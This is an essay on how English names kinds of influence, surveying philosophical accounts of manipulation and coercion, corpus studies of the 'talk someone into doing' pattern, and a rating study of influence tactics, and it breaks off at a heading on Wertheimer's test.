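# Persuasion, manipulation, coercion, seduction and steering: the English vocabulary for influence

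## Five words for influence

Persuasion, manipulation, coercion, seduction and steering are five common general words in English for getting other people to do things. All five are kinds of influence, meaning any way one party changes what another believes, feels, wants or does. The influencer may be a person, an organisation or a system such as a recommendation algorithm. The person influenced is the target. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers all use these words but draw the boundaries between them in different places.

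*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a case. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. He has given her reasons to do X, without success, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try next.

| | What Irving does | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|
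| 1 | Charms Tonya so that she wants to please him | charm offensive |
| 2 | Talks up X and talks down Y beyond what the facts support | |
| 3 | Makes her feel guilty for preferring Y | guilt trip |
| 4 | Puts her in an emotional state in which X seems more fitting than it is | |
| 5 | Convinces her that her friends will scorn or reject her over Y | peer pressure |
| 6 | Makes her feel bad about herself, then presents Y as confirming it or X as the cure | negging |
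| 7 | Keeps on asking | nagging |
| 8 | Gets her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his | gaslighting |
| 9 | Lets her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she does Y | emotional blackmail |
| 10 | Draws her attention to something about Y that she fears, and feeds the fear | |

Noggle thinks one could reasonably call each of these tactics manipulation, but he allows for exceptions. If Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty for wanting it may not be manipulation. He adds that we might also rule out some of the tactics if we had a well-supported theory of manipulation.

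This case helps to distinguish the five general words, if only roughly. Irving first tried rational persuasion, offering Tonya reasons and evidence that she could assess for herself. On the standard view, he would have coerced her if he had threatened her with something so bad that Y stopped being an acceptable choice. Manipulation is usually supposed to be neither of these, and its exact definition is disputed. Seduction arouses a desire in the target, often against an earlier judgement or resolve. Irving's charm comes close to seduction, at least if Tonya had resolved not to give in to him. Steering means adjusting what a person encounters so that a chosen outcome becomes more likely, as a cafeteria manager does by putting the healthier food at eye level. The word implies no particular means or intent.

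Philosophers divide up influence a little differently. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, sets manipulation beside coercion and rational persuasion as one of many ways of influencing behaviour. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Neither list includes seduction or steering, and Cohen's includes deception, which is not one of the five words. Deception can occur in several of the five kinds of influence. Irving might lie while pretending to give reasons, or bluff about ending the friendship. It therefore seems better to check for deception in every case than to treat it as a separate kind.

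The claim to test is that English has names for many particular tactics ("guilt trip", "gaslighting", "negging"), while its general words for influence overlap in meaning and differ in how much blame they imply.

### Overlap, blame and the history of the words

Dictionary definitions of these words overlap. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines *seduce* as to "persuade" somebody by making a thing seem very attractive. Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of seduce* does the same, and one of its examples is a man who seduces people into following him by telling them lies, so persuasion in this usage includes lying. Dictionary.com adds that *seduce* often implies "a subtle manipulation", and its explanation of *coerce* begins with "manipulate" as one form coercion can take. Together, these entries suggest that some seduction is persuasion, some is manipulation, and some manipulation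 is coercion.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because learner's dictionaries keep their definitions to common words, and "persuade" may mean only "get" there, without implying anything about reasons. But that is still a loose use of "persuade" that learners will pick up. Surveys would be needed to show how speakers classify actual tactics.

The verb *manipulate* implies blame in only some of its senses. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary labels it "disapproving" when it is used of people and public opinion, but not when it means working gears, processing information or resetting joints. Merriam-Webster likewise separates skilful management from playing on someone by "artful, unfair, or insidious means", especially for one's own advantage. Oxford gives *seduce* no such label, although its definition of the sexual sense singles out targets who are younger or less experienced,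 which is hardly neutral.

Etymology helps explain why these words feel so different, though it does not fix what they mean now. Three of them came into English from Latin in the fifteenth century. Merriam-Webster's *Persuade* traces the verb to *persuadere*, from elements meaning "thoroughly" and "advise" or "urge", and notes a link with "sweet". "Coerce" goes back to *coercere*, to confine or restrain, according to Merriam-Webster's *Coerce*. Merriam-Webster's *Seduce* gives that word's root as meaning to lead away. People could be seduced from things other than chastity. The first sense in A Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue's *Seduce* (2000) is getting someone to break a bond of service or loyalty to a master, which includes luring away another man's apprentice.

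"Manipulate" is much younger, and it first referred to work done by hand. Merriam-Webster derives it, through "manipulation", from a French verb for handling chemical apparatus, and dates its first known use to 1834, in the sense of operating something by hand. Dictionary.com's *manipulate* dates the verb slightly earlier, to between 1820 and 1830. Under the noun, *Noah Webster's 1828 Dictionary* lists digging ore, preparing substances for experiments and preparing drugs, but nothing about people. The entry *Manipulate* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) includes the phrase "manipulate a convention of delegates". If the dictionaries kept pace with speech, the word was first applied to people some time between 1828 and 1913.

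The 1913 entry uses delegates to illustrate controlling someone's action "by management", which sounds almost neutral. The words "artfully or fraudulently" introduce the examples about accounts, election returns and the stock market. In that entry, at least, the open accusation is about falsifying figures, whereas in today's learner's dictionary it is about how people are handled.

### Seven features of a case

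The words overlap, so it helps to describe a case before choosing a word for it. The answers to seven questions supply most of that description, and the interactions between Irving and Tonya give an example of each.

- Does the influence remove options? Once Irving makes his friendship depend on X (tactic 9), Tonya can no longer do Y and keep him as a friend.
- Does it apply pressure? Nagging (tactic 7) makes holding out more tiresome and tells Tonya nothing new about X.
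- Is the information accurate? Not when Irving overstates the advantages of X (tactic 2).
- Is the target aware of the influence? Tonya can hardly miss the nagging, but gaslighting (tactic 8) would probably fail if she saw what Irving was doing.
- Does it work through reasons? Irving's first attempt did. His charm (tactic 1) gives her a wish to please him, which has no bearing on whether X is a good idea.
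- Does the influencer intend it? Irving does, as the case describes him, but a friend who sulks out of habit could put Tonya under the same strain with no plan at all.
- Whose interests does it serve? The bare case leaves this open. In one of Noggle's later variants Irving manipulates Tonya for her own good, to keep her from going back to an abusive partner whom she has decided to leave.

A single scale would be simpler than five words, but it may not capture every difference between kinds of influence. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arranged ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force" that runs from compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He drew the line between forcing someone and merely getting them to act somewhere in the stretch for manipulation or persuasion. The scale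 sensibly orders dragging Tonya to do X, threatening her, sulking at her and asking her nicely. Exaggeration has no obvious place on it, since a glowing but false account of X need not put more pressure on Tonya than an honest one would.

The features can also occur separately within a single episode. The philosopher Joel Rudinow describes a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He pretends to be about to kill himself, and a police officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist on duty does not believe him, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. Noggle thinks it correct to say that the man manipulated both of them, though the officer acted on a false belief and the psychiatrist, who was not deceived, lost the option of turning him away.

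The line between changing someone's situation and working on her mind is also unclear. Irving's emotional blackmail changes Tonya's situation in that she can no longer choose Y and keep his friendship. Yet it seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as Iago's trick in *Othello*, where he plants a handkerchief to make Othello suspicious of his wife.

Intention is not a yes-or-no matter either. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, argues that for manipulation it is enough to aim at getting your way and be reckless about how you do it. Someone who insists on conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but then has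 to explain why small children, who are too young for elaborate plans, often seem manipulative.

### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer: which forms of influence are manipulation (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Cohen likewise separates the meaning of the word from the moral status of manipulation.

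How someone defines manipulation limits what they can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation and be wrong, because a good suit on one day is hardly evidence of what the applicant is like on other days, and it is not a threat. Few people would accept that conclusion, and anyone who rejects it must give up either the wide definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong.

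The view that manipulation is always wrong has trouble even with a narrower definition of manipulation. Noggle changes the story so that Tonya is a terrorist in custody who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who needs to know where it is. His tactics look as manipulative as before, but they also look justified. One weaker view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always some moral reason against it, which other considerations can outweigh. Another is that it is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong, but in some situations the presumption fails and no moral reason against it remains. If Irving had an honest method that would work equally well, the first view would give him a moral reason to prefer it, but the second would not if the presumption had failed. Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation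 is not wrong at all (misdirection in sport is a plausible example) and that weightier considerations can still justify manipulation where it is wrong.

The main explanations of why manipulation is wrong are that it harms the target, that it undermines her autonomy, and that it treats her as a thing to operate. The variant with the abusive partner is a problem for the first two. Irving does Tonya good and helps her keep to a decision she made freely, yet it seems it would have been better if he had found another way. A defender of the autonomy explanation can answer that he undermines her autonomy for an evening but strengthens it over the years. The third explanation fits the case more easily. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", an image close to the chemist's apparatus in the word's history.

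### Moralised definitions

A moralised definition would be a shortcut to answering both questions at once. It makes wrongness part of a word's meaning, as "murder" means wrongful killing. "Manipulation" could then mean wrongful influence, perhaps excluding coercion. The interrogator would not be a counterexample, because if he did nothing wrong, he did not manipulate anyone.

The philosopher Allen Wood argues against defining words in this way. He thinks a moral argument should identify objective facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn or approve it, and that "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" are more useful as names for such facts. Under a definition of the kind he rejects, we would have to decide whether Irving's guilt trip is wrong before we could call it manipulation, so "it was manipulation" could not be our reason for thinking it wrong. Wood had already made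 this argument about exploitation in *Exploitation* (1995), where he describes it as making use of a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability. That description does not contain the word "unjust", so we can still ask what is bad about the practice.

In ordinary use, people who call an influence manipulation are typically casting it in a bad light, so a definition with no blame in it misses part of what they mean. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues do use "manipulation" neutrally, more or less as a synonym for "influence", which may suit research on how people affect each other's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since so much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. But someone whose sister tells him that he manipulated her will take it as criticism.

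The reply is right about usage, but it does not justify the shortcut. A definition can explain why people blame manipulation without assuming that it is wrong, by tying it to a feature they have independent reasons to dislike, such as deception. Wood's objection does not apply to such a definition, and most philosophers who write on manipulation share his preference for avoiding fully moralised definitions. A wholly neutral definition is also possible, but its author must still explain what makes the wrongful cases wrong, and readers will still hear the word as an accusation, however it is defined.

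## What English has words for

English has many verbs for getting people to do things. Many of them fit a pattern that linguists call the *into*-causative, "verb someone into doing something", as in "he tricked me into signing" or "she talked them into staying". The verb describes how one person influenced another, and the "-ing" phrase describes what the other person did as a result. A list of the verbs that people use in this pattern is therefore a rough inventory of the means of influence that English can name.

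### Verbs that fit "into doing"

In *The INTO-CAUSATIVE construction in English*, Kim and Davies (2015) searched 1.32 billion words of British and American text for a verb followed within a few words by "into" and an "-ing" form. They removed by hand sentences such as "turned the highways into parking lots", where nobody gets anybody to do anything. This left 20,129 examples, whose verbs included 335 that three earlier studies had not listed.

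The figure of 335 overstates the settled vocabulary. Of those verbs, 200 appeared only in a collection of web pages, each in either British or American pages but not both. Together they account for 244 examples, so most are probably improvised. One British page describes a social worker who "cuddled" somebody into doing work experience, and an American complains that Burger King is trying to "depress me into getting fat". Readers can follow both because the pattern supplies the idea of causing someone to act and the verb only has to suggest how. A speaker who lacks a name for a tactic can therefore make one up. Kim and Davies conclude that any verb can enter the pattern if people can read it as a cause.

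The pattern has also become much more common. In a historical collection of American texts, Kim and Davies found 1.69 uses per million words at the start of the nineteenth century and 31.01 at the start of the twenty-first.

In their present-day American collection, the most common verbs are "talk" (742 examples), "trick" (390) and "fool" (261). "Coerce", "manipulate" and "seduce" are all in the top fifteen, and "persuade" and "steer" also occur in the pattern. So the grammar doesn't distinguish these five general words, which name whole classes of influence, from the verbs for particular tactics.

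The pattern also lets speakers separate trying from succeeding. "Irving nagged Tonya to do X" leaves open whether she did it, whereas "Irving nagged Tonya into doing X" means that she did. Kim and Davies give the example of someone who is offered a bribe to spy on a prince. She may refuse even if you bribe her to spy, but if you bribed her into spying, she did it. The contrast depends on the verb, though, since "he forced her to marry him" already implies that she married him.

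English can distinguish some kinds of influence even with plain verbs. Irving can make Tonya do something, have her do it, get her to do it, or let her do it. "Make" suggests that she has little say, "have" that he can simply arrange it, "get" that it takes some effort, and "let" that he stands aside. French uses *faire* with an infinitive for much of what "make", "have" and "get" cover. This comparison makes it hard to call English unusually poor in such forms, though one comparison isn't enough to show that it is unusually rich.

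### Grouping the verbs

Linguists disagree about how to classify these verbs. Kim and Davies describe a scheme by Susan Hunston and Gill Francis that has three groups: verbs for making someone feel something, usually something bad ("frighten", "embarrass"), verbs for using language cleverly or forcefully ("coax", "badger"), and verbs for deceiving ("fool", "con"). Juhani Rudanko uses six groups, including force, fear, enticement and a class for verbs such as "lead" that don't specify any means. Hunston and Francis class "badger" as clever or forceful language, but Rudanko puts it with the verbs for arousing fear.

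"Blackmail" is a better example, because the same two linguists classified it differently in two papers. Gries and Stefanowitsch (2004), in *Covarying Collexemes in the Into-causative*, suggested three classes (trickery, physical force and verbal persuasion) and put "blackmail" under verbal persuasion, next to "coax". Wulff, Stefanowitsch and Gries (2007), in *Brutal Brits and persuasive Americans*, used a new set of six classes and gave "blackmail" as their example of threatening. Both choices are reasonable, since a blackmailer uses words and also makes a threat. Presumably they understood the word the same way both times and changed only the heading.

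To arrive at the six classes, each of the three authors sorted the verbs alone, and then they compared results. Where they had differed, they reclassified the verbs so that as few classes as possible would cover as many verbs as possible. That is sensible for statistics, but it means the classes partly reflect convenience.

The individual verbs are much more informative than the headings. A reader learns a good deal more about a situation from a verb such as "hoodwink" than from "manipulate". Gries and Stefanowitsch took 6,288 examples from the *Guardian* and looked for pairs of verbs that occur together more often than chance predicts. People in these articles are misled, hoodwinked and lured into buying, but panicked and forced into selling. They are tortured, beaten and intimidated into confessing. Torture typically makes people talk, but "intimidate" is tied even more strongly to "keep"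 than to "confess", always in the phrase "keep quiet". Newspapers report more torture and fraud than most of us meet, so the pairs would probably look different in family conversation.

### A pattern that hints at manipulation

The pattern "into doing something" may itself make the influencer seem suspect. According to Wulff and colleagues, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that verbs used in this pattern imply manipulation, or are at least compatible with it. On her account, you can trick, manoeuvre or talk someone into doing something, but you cannot encourage or induce them into doing it.

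Wierzbicka's claim holds up well as a tendency, though it is too strong as a rule. Kim and Davies found 15 examples of "encourage someone into doing" and 12 with "induce", but "encourage someone to do" was nearly a thousand times as common as its "into" counterpart, with 14,694 examples. Some of the exceptions even support her point. Wulff and colleagues quote a *Guardian* sentence about the victims of the Barings bank collapse, who were being "encouraged – some would say manipulated – into" focusing on Malaysia. The journalist seems to have felt that "encouraged into" already suggested manipulation.

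Neutral verbs such as "lead", "guide", "influence" and "steer" do occur in the pattern. Kim and Davies counted 638 examples with 25 such verbs, about 3% of their total. Rudanko had suggested that these neutral uses were an innovation led by British English. Kim and Davies agreed that they are more common in Britain, but found that the seven verbs Rudanko had studied had become rarer in American texts since the mid-twentieth century. However, Davies and Kim (2019) list neutral and positive verbs among the pattern's relatively recent changes, so the trend is unclear.

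If Wierzbicka is roughly right, English speakers can suggest manipulation without using the word. Someone who says "Irving talked Tonya into it" describes what Irving did as talking, which is innocent, and doesn't accuse him of lying or making threats. But the sentence implies that Tonya was reluctant and that Irving wore her down or got round her. Speakers often want to suggest exactly this, and they can't do it as lightly with any of the five general words.

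### British force and American talk

Wulff and colleagues also asked whether British and American writers use different verbs in the pattern. They compared 6,287 examples from the *Guardian* with 3,467 from the *Los Angeles Times*, and tested which verbs appeared in one paper more often than chance would predict. "Talk" was by far the most typically American verb. It occurred 478 times in the *Los Angeles Times*, compared with about 238 expected if both papers used it at the same rate. The most typically British verbs were "pressurize", "bounce", "panic" and "bully".

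The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than its numbers support. More verbs of physical force were distinctively British (17) than distinctively American (9). But when the authors added up how strongly each verb was tied to its variety, the totals for physical force were close, at 88 for British English and 82 for American. They conclude that force is strongly associated with the pattern in both. Part of the remaining difference is only in word form, since "pressurize" heads the British list and "pressure" is second on the American one. The clearest finding is that Americans use "talk someone into" a great deal. The authors connect some of the differences with American ideas about freedom of movement, but warn that such interpretations are subjective and rest on one construction.

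One newspaper per country is a narrow basis, and Kim and Davies repeated the comparison with a wider range of texts. They report that the earlier findings broadly held, with "talk" again more American and "force" and "bully" more British. The pattern was less consistent for verbs of deception. "Dupe", "fool" and "delude" were more American in the web pages, while "con", "mislead" and "deceive" were more British in the other collections.

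The two linguists summarize the American verbs as dealing with "persuasion" and "mental coercion", and their examples include "talk", "shame", "dupe" and "fool". A philosopher who reserved "persuasion" for giving reasons would not group duping with it. The linguists were writing carefully about verbs of influence and had hundreds of precise ones in front of them, but they still used the general words loosely in their summary.

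### Persuading and convincing

Perhaps other languages have better general words. The usual example is the difference between convincing someone and persuading them. French has *convaincre* and *persuader*, and German has *überzeugen* (roughly "convince") and *überreden* (closer to "talk into"). English has the same pair of words as French, so if it blurs the distinction, that is because of how people use them.

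The distinction between persuasion and conviction isn't obvious, even to French authors. *Vocabularies of social influence* (Huma, Stokoe and Sikveland, 2020) traces the debate back to Rousseau, who in 1762 separated persuasion, which moves people to act by appealing to their emotions, from conviction, which uses reason to change their minds. In their treatise on argumentation, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca instead called arguments persuasive if they suit a particular audience and convincing if they should hold for anybody. A rational appeal to the interests of local farmers may have no force for anyone else, so Rousseau would count it as conviction, while Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca would count it as persuasion. Those two conceded that the difference is "always unprecise and in practice must remain so".

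Huma and colleagues also report a more social explanation from the marketing scholar Jean-Noël Kapferer. He thinks French speakers readily admit to having been convinced but avoid saying they were persuaded, because it sounds like being defeated by someone else. If so, they do distinguish the two words, but more by how embarrassing each is to the person influenced than by the kind of argument used.

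Advice on English usage also distinguishes "persuade" from "convince" by grammar. You persuade somebody to do something, and you convince her that something is so. Huma and colleagues found that speakers of British English do not always follow this rule. They searched more than 100 hours of recorded talk for spontaneous uses of words for influence. The recordings came from 11 settings, including calls to mediation services, police interviews, sales calls and student mealtimes. They found only 46 cases: 15 of "persuade" and its relatives, 15 of "changing someone's mind", 11 of "convince", and five others, among them "schmooze" and "hoodwink".

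Their main finding is that speakers said "persuade" when treating the influence as something a person might have to answer for. Speakers did not use "convince" or "change someone's mind" in this way. Their explanation is that influencing people limits their autonomy a little, and the choice of word shows how far the speaker thinks the influencer was entitled to limit it. This goes against a common view among researchers that persuasion is a neutral tool that people can use for good or bad ends.

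Fifteen uses of "persuade" are too few to show how a whole country speaks. The sample also leans towards delicate situations, with 18 cases from mediation calls and nine from negotiations with people in crisis. But the method has an advantage over definitions and questionnaires, because nobody had asked these speakers to think about the words. If the finding is right, English speakers do distinguish between persuading and convincing. The difference has to do with accountability, so the philosophers' distinction between reason and emotion would not predict which word speakers use.

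While searching, Huma and colleagues also noticed that speakers often tried to influence one another but rarely used words such as "persuade" for what they were doing to the person in front of them. They mostly used these words to talk about past or planned influence. That may help explain why the general words so easily come to imply praise or blame.

### How people sort tactics

In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary speakers how they would classify given tactics. They begin with a friend who gets you to come to the pub, although you can't afford it, by implying that you would be a bad friend if you refused. Is that persuasion, manipulation or coercion?

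To get a list of tactics that would apply in many settings, the researchers screened 2,129 publications and drew 42 techniques from those that described one-to-one conversation. They dropped two ("concede an argument" and "withdraw a claim") after participants in a small pilot had trouble understanding them. In the main study, 164 people in the UK rated the other 40. Participants imagined a speaker trying to get them to do something that would benefit the speaker, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from an employer. They placed each technique on a single scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion), and rated how harmful the technique itself was, how successful it would be, how much choice it would leave them, and how hidden the speaker's intentions would be.

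The table gives the average ratings for nine of the techniques. A high number means more harm, less choice or more hidden intentions. The last column gives the group that the paper's statistical analysis put each technique in.

| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Lack of choice | Covertness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.33 | 3.54 | persuasion |
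| Use humour | 2.81 | 2.22 | 2.72 | 4.75 | persuasion |
| Be friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 2.94 | 5.06 | persuasion |
| Make a request | 3.52 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.61 | unclear |
| Promise rewards | 3.53 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 2.76 | unclear |
| Elicit guilt | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.69 | 3.13 | manipulative-coercion |
| Apply peer pressure | 4.87 | 4.60 | 3.61 | 2.66 | manipulative-coercion |
| State contractual terms | 5.04 | 4.42 | 4.64 | 2.98 | manipulative-coercion |
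| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 4.31 | 1.71 | manipulative-coercion |

As one would expect, giving reasons is the most persuasive technique and making threats is the most coercive. The friend in the pub example, who uses guilt, falls slightly on the coercive side of manipulation.

A cluster analysis then sorted the ratings into groups of similar ones. Two groups fitted best. One was named "Persuasion" and the other "Manipulative-Coercion", because manipulation and coercion did not separate. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into the persuasion group and 12 into the other. The remaining 10 split too evenly to assign. They included promising rewards, making an emotional plea, referring to social norms and making a request.

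More surprisingly, the persuasion group was more covert than the other. Participants thought they would know what someone wanted if he threatened them, but would be less sure if he was joking or being helpful. This seems to count against the popular theory that manipulation is hidden influence.

The result is weaker evidence against the hidden-influence theory than it might seem. None of the 40 techniques is plain lying, and gaslighting appears only as a suggested addition to the list. Yet Gries and Stefanowitsch found that verbs of trickery are the class most strongly associated with the "into doing" pattern, with "trick" and "fool" ranked first and second. A study that left out most of the hidden tactics could hardly find that the manipulative ones were hidden. It does show that friendliness and humour can conceal a purpose without people calling them manipulative, which defenders of the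 theory have to explain.

Muir and colleagues report that a technique's place on the persuasion-to-coercion scale correlated with harm at 0.42, but hardly at all with lack of choice (−0.11) or covertness (−0.05). These correlations seem to show whether people who give high ratings on one scale also give high ratings on another, because the sample size given for them is 164, the number of participants. It would be astonishing if ordinary people saw no link between coercion and a loss of choice, and the figures probably don't show that.

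Across the 40 published averages, a technique's coerciveness has a correlation of about 0.94 with harm, about 0.67 with lack of choice and about −0.62 with covertness. As a group, then, the participants thought that more coercive techniques leave less choice, but harm was a much better predictor of how coercive they considered a technique.

Even threats scored only 4.31 out of 7 for lack of choice, lower than stating contractual terms. Muir and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate their freedom to resist. The wording of the scale may also have mattered, because it asked whether participants would be able to choose whether to comply, not whether they would have an *acceptable* alternative. Someone being mugged, for example, can truthfully answer that she could refuse.

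There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the two groups. The single scale placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so participants could not rate a tactic as both manipulative and coercive, or as neither. Placement on that scale was also one of the three ratings used in the cluster analysis, along with harm and covertness, so it is unsurprising that the groups differ on it. When all five ratings were included, three of five runs produced three groups, although the fit was poor. The averages for guilt and threats are two points apart on a seven-point scale, which suggests that people see a difference between them, even though the analysis put both in one group.

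The study also gave participants dictionary definitions of the three words. That makes the answers easier to compare, but they partly reflect how people apply a definition they have just read. The lack of detail in the scenario probably added to the confusion. People were almost evenly divided over "make a request", and they may well have been picturing different requests, since asking a friend for an hour's unpaid help is very different from asking her to rob her employer.

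### Which shortage is real

English has many verbs for influence and a pattern for making more. These verbs often describe an episode in more detail than any of the five general words do.

General terms are scarcer. "Influence" covers everything, and "steer" and "lead" avoid implying blame, but English seems to lack an ordinary word for influence that neither gives reasons nor threatens, without the blame that "manipulation" carries. Muir and colleagues had a related difficulty naming their results. They called joking and friendliness "covert persuasion", a phrase they themselves find paradoxical, and had to join two words with a hyphen to label the other group.

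Disagreement about the general words English already has is a more serious problem than any missing word. Huma and colleagues cite a count of more than twenty definitions of "persuasion" alone. A new term would soon lead to similar disagreement, because people would still have to decide whether to group blackmail with threats or with talk, and whether a joke that makes someone more receptive is persuasion. French has two established words for convincing and persuading, and its theorists still disagree about the boundary between them.

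## Coercion and the loss of acceptable options

When Muir and colleagues asked people to rate 40 influence techniques, threats came out closest to coercion. Most philosophers would agree, but they have found it hard to define a threat. A travel agent who tells a customer that she gets no holiday unless she pays is attaching an unwelcome consequence to refusal, just as someone making a threat does, but nobody thinks he is coercing her.

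Earlier writers rarely analysed the word at length. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Scott Anderson describes how Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant associated coercion with force and punishment, especially by the state. The modern debate starts with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Most later philosophers have worked within his framework or argued against it.

### Nozick's conditions

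Suppose a racketeer tells a shopkeeper to pay him $200 a week or he will wreck her stock. On Nozick's analysis, which Anderson simplifies a little, the racketeer coerces her if and only if all of the following are true:

1. He aims to keep her from doing something, in this case refusing to pay.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that if she refuses, he will bring about a consequence that makes refusing less desirable to her than paying.
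4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. Part of her reason for not refusing is to make that consequence less likely.

The fifth condition makes success part of the meaning of "coerce", just as "coerced her into paying" implies that she paid. If the shopkeeper throws the racketeer out, the racketeer has only attempted coercion. Most theorists seem to accept this, though Anderson points out that success may depend only on the target's mood that day. Some writers therefore say that the racketeer acted coercively even if he did not coerce her. This seems a sensible compromise because it lets us describe his action separately from its effect on her.

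The sixth condition requires the threat to work in the right way. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener imagines a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over her money because she pities the robber, so he hasn't coerced her.

A university course handout, *Coercion* (2026), goes through other cases that Nozick's full list of conditions excludes. In one, someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot, but you stop out of caution because you think he has seen a loose rock above you. Nozick therefore requires that the target knows she has received a threat. In another, a man says that he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You may well stop talking, but only because he would no longer hear you. Nozick doesn't count this as coercion, so he also requires that the target stands to be worse off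 if she defies the threat.

The full version also separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that he will close the factory if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to deter them, he is threatening them. If he would close anyway and only wants to inform them, he is warning them. The hard case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing the vote. Nozick's test is whether making the union vote less attractive is part of his reason for deciding to close. Here it is a reason only for the announcement, so he is giving a warning.

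None of these conditions covers direct force. If the racketeer holds the shopkeeper back and empties the till, she has not chosen anything, so on Nozick's analysis he has not coerced her. Kiener uses "physical coercion" for such cases and "volitional coercion" for threats. Writers in law and medicine often use "coercion" to include physical force, as when they speak of coercing psychiatric patients into treatment by force.

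### A protection racket in numbers

Nozick's third condition requires a way to tell threats from offers, as comparing two shopkeepers shows. The first shopkeeper normally makes $1,000 a week, and the racketeer would do $700 of damage in any week she refused to pay. The second has a similar shop in a rougher area, where vandals already cost her $700 a week. A security firm with no connection to the vandals offers her a guard for $200 a week, which would prevent all the damage.

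| Weekly profit | Racketeer's shopkeeper | Security firm's shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | $1,000 | $300 |
| If she pays | $800 | $800 |
| If she refuses | $300 | $300 |

Once they have heard the proposals, the two shopkeepers face the same choice. Each would be $500 a week better off paying than refusing, so each will presumably pay. They differ only in what they earned before the proposal, shown in the first row. The racketeer is threatening his shopkeeper, because refusing would cut her income from $1,000 a week to $300. The security firm is making an offer, because the other shopkeeper already makes $300 and would lose nothing by refusing.

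A proposal is a threat if the outcome that the target likes less is worse than the baseline, the situation against which we judge the proposal. The test uses the worse outcome because some proposals combine a threat with an offer. Suppose the racketeer also sends local restaurants to the shop as customers, so that paying him leaves her with $1,100. She now gains $100 over her old $1,000 if she pays, but still drops to $300 if she refuses. Philosophers call this combination a "throffer", and it counts as a threat under this test.

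### What to compare the proposal with

The numbers distinguish the threat from the offer because the first shopkeeper's position before the racketeer arrived is obvious. Suppose instead that he has wrecked $700 of her stock every week for a year without asking for anything, and now asks for $200 to stop. Her normal weekly profit is now $300. Refusing leaves her no worse off than in a normal week, so by this test his demand counts as an offer, just like the security firm's.

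In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what would normally happen, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. The moral comparison fits much better with the ordinary judgement that the owner is coercing the slave.

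In another of Nozick's cases, the two baselines give the opposite results. A drug dealer tells an addicted regular customer that he will stop selling to him unless he beats somebody up. The customer normally gets his drugs for money, so losing them makes him worse off than usual. But nobody thinks the dealer morally ought to supply him, so against a moral baseline this looks like an offer with unpleasant terms. Nozick proposes using whichever baseline the target prefers when the two differ. The slave would rather not be beaten and the addict would rather keep his supply, so both have received threats.

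This solution gives plausible results in both cases, but it isn't clear why preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree. Michael Gorr argues that preferences should always decide. But people can prefer almost anything. Anderson's encyclopedia entry objects that on Gorr's criteria, an electricity company would apparently coerce its customers by threatening to cut off anyone who doesn't pay, since they would no doubt like free electricity.

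The normal course of events is an awkward baseline even when there is no injustice. A second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), reports Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than last week, but he is only making them a worse offer.

A rescuer who demands a fortune from a drowning man is a hard case for both baselines. If people in boats normally save swimmers in difficulty, he is threatening to withhold help the man could expect, but if they normally row past, he is making an offer. It would be odd for coercion to depend on how often local boaters help swimmers.

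A moral baseline seems better, because the rescuer ought to help when it is easy and safe. But the result depends on what kind of duty this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* contrast throwing someone overboard, which violates her rights, with refusing to pull her out, which may not. If only violations of rights count as falling below the baseline, the rescuer can name any price without threatening or coercing anyone.

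| Proposal | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what ought to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A robber demands a wallet at gunpoint | threat | threat |
| An owner will skip a slave's beating if he does A | offer | threat |
| A dealer will cut off an addict unless he beats somebody up | threat | offer |
| A rescuer demands a fortune from a drowning man | threat only where rescue is normal | threat if the man has a right to rescue, otherwise disputed |

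### Wertheimer's test

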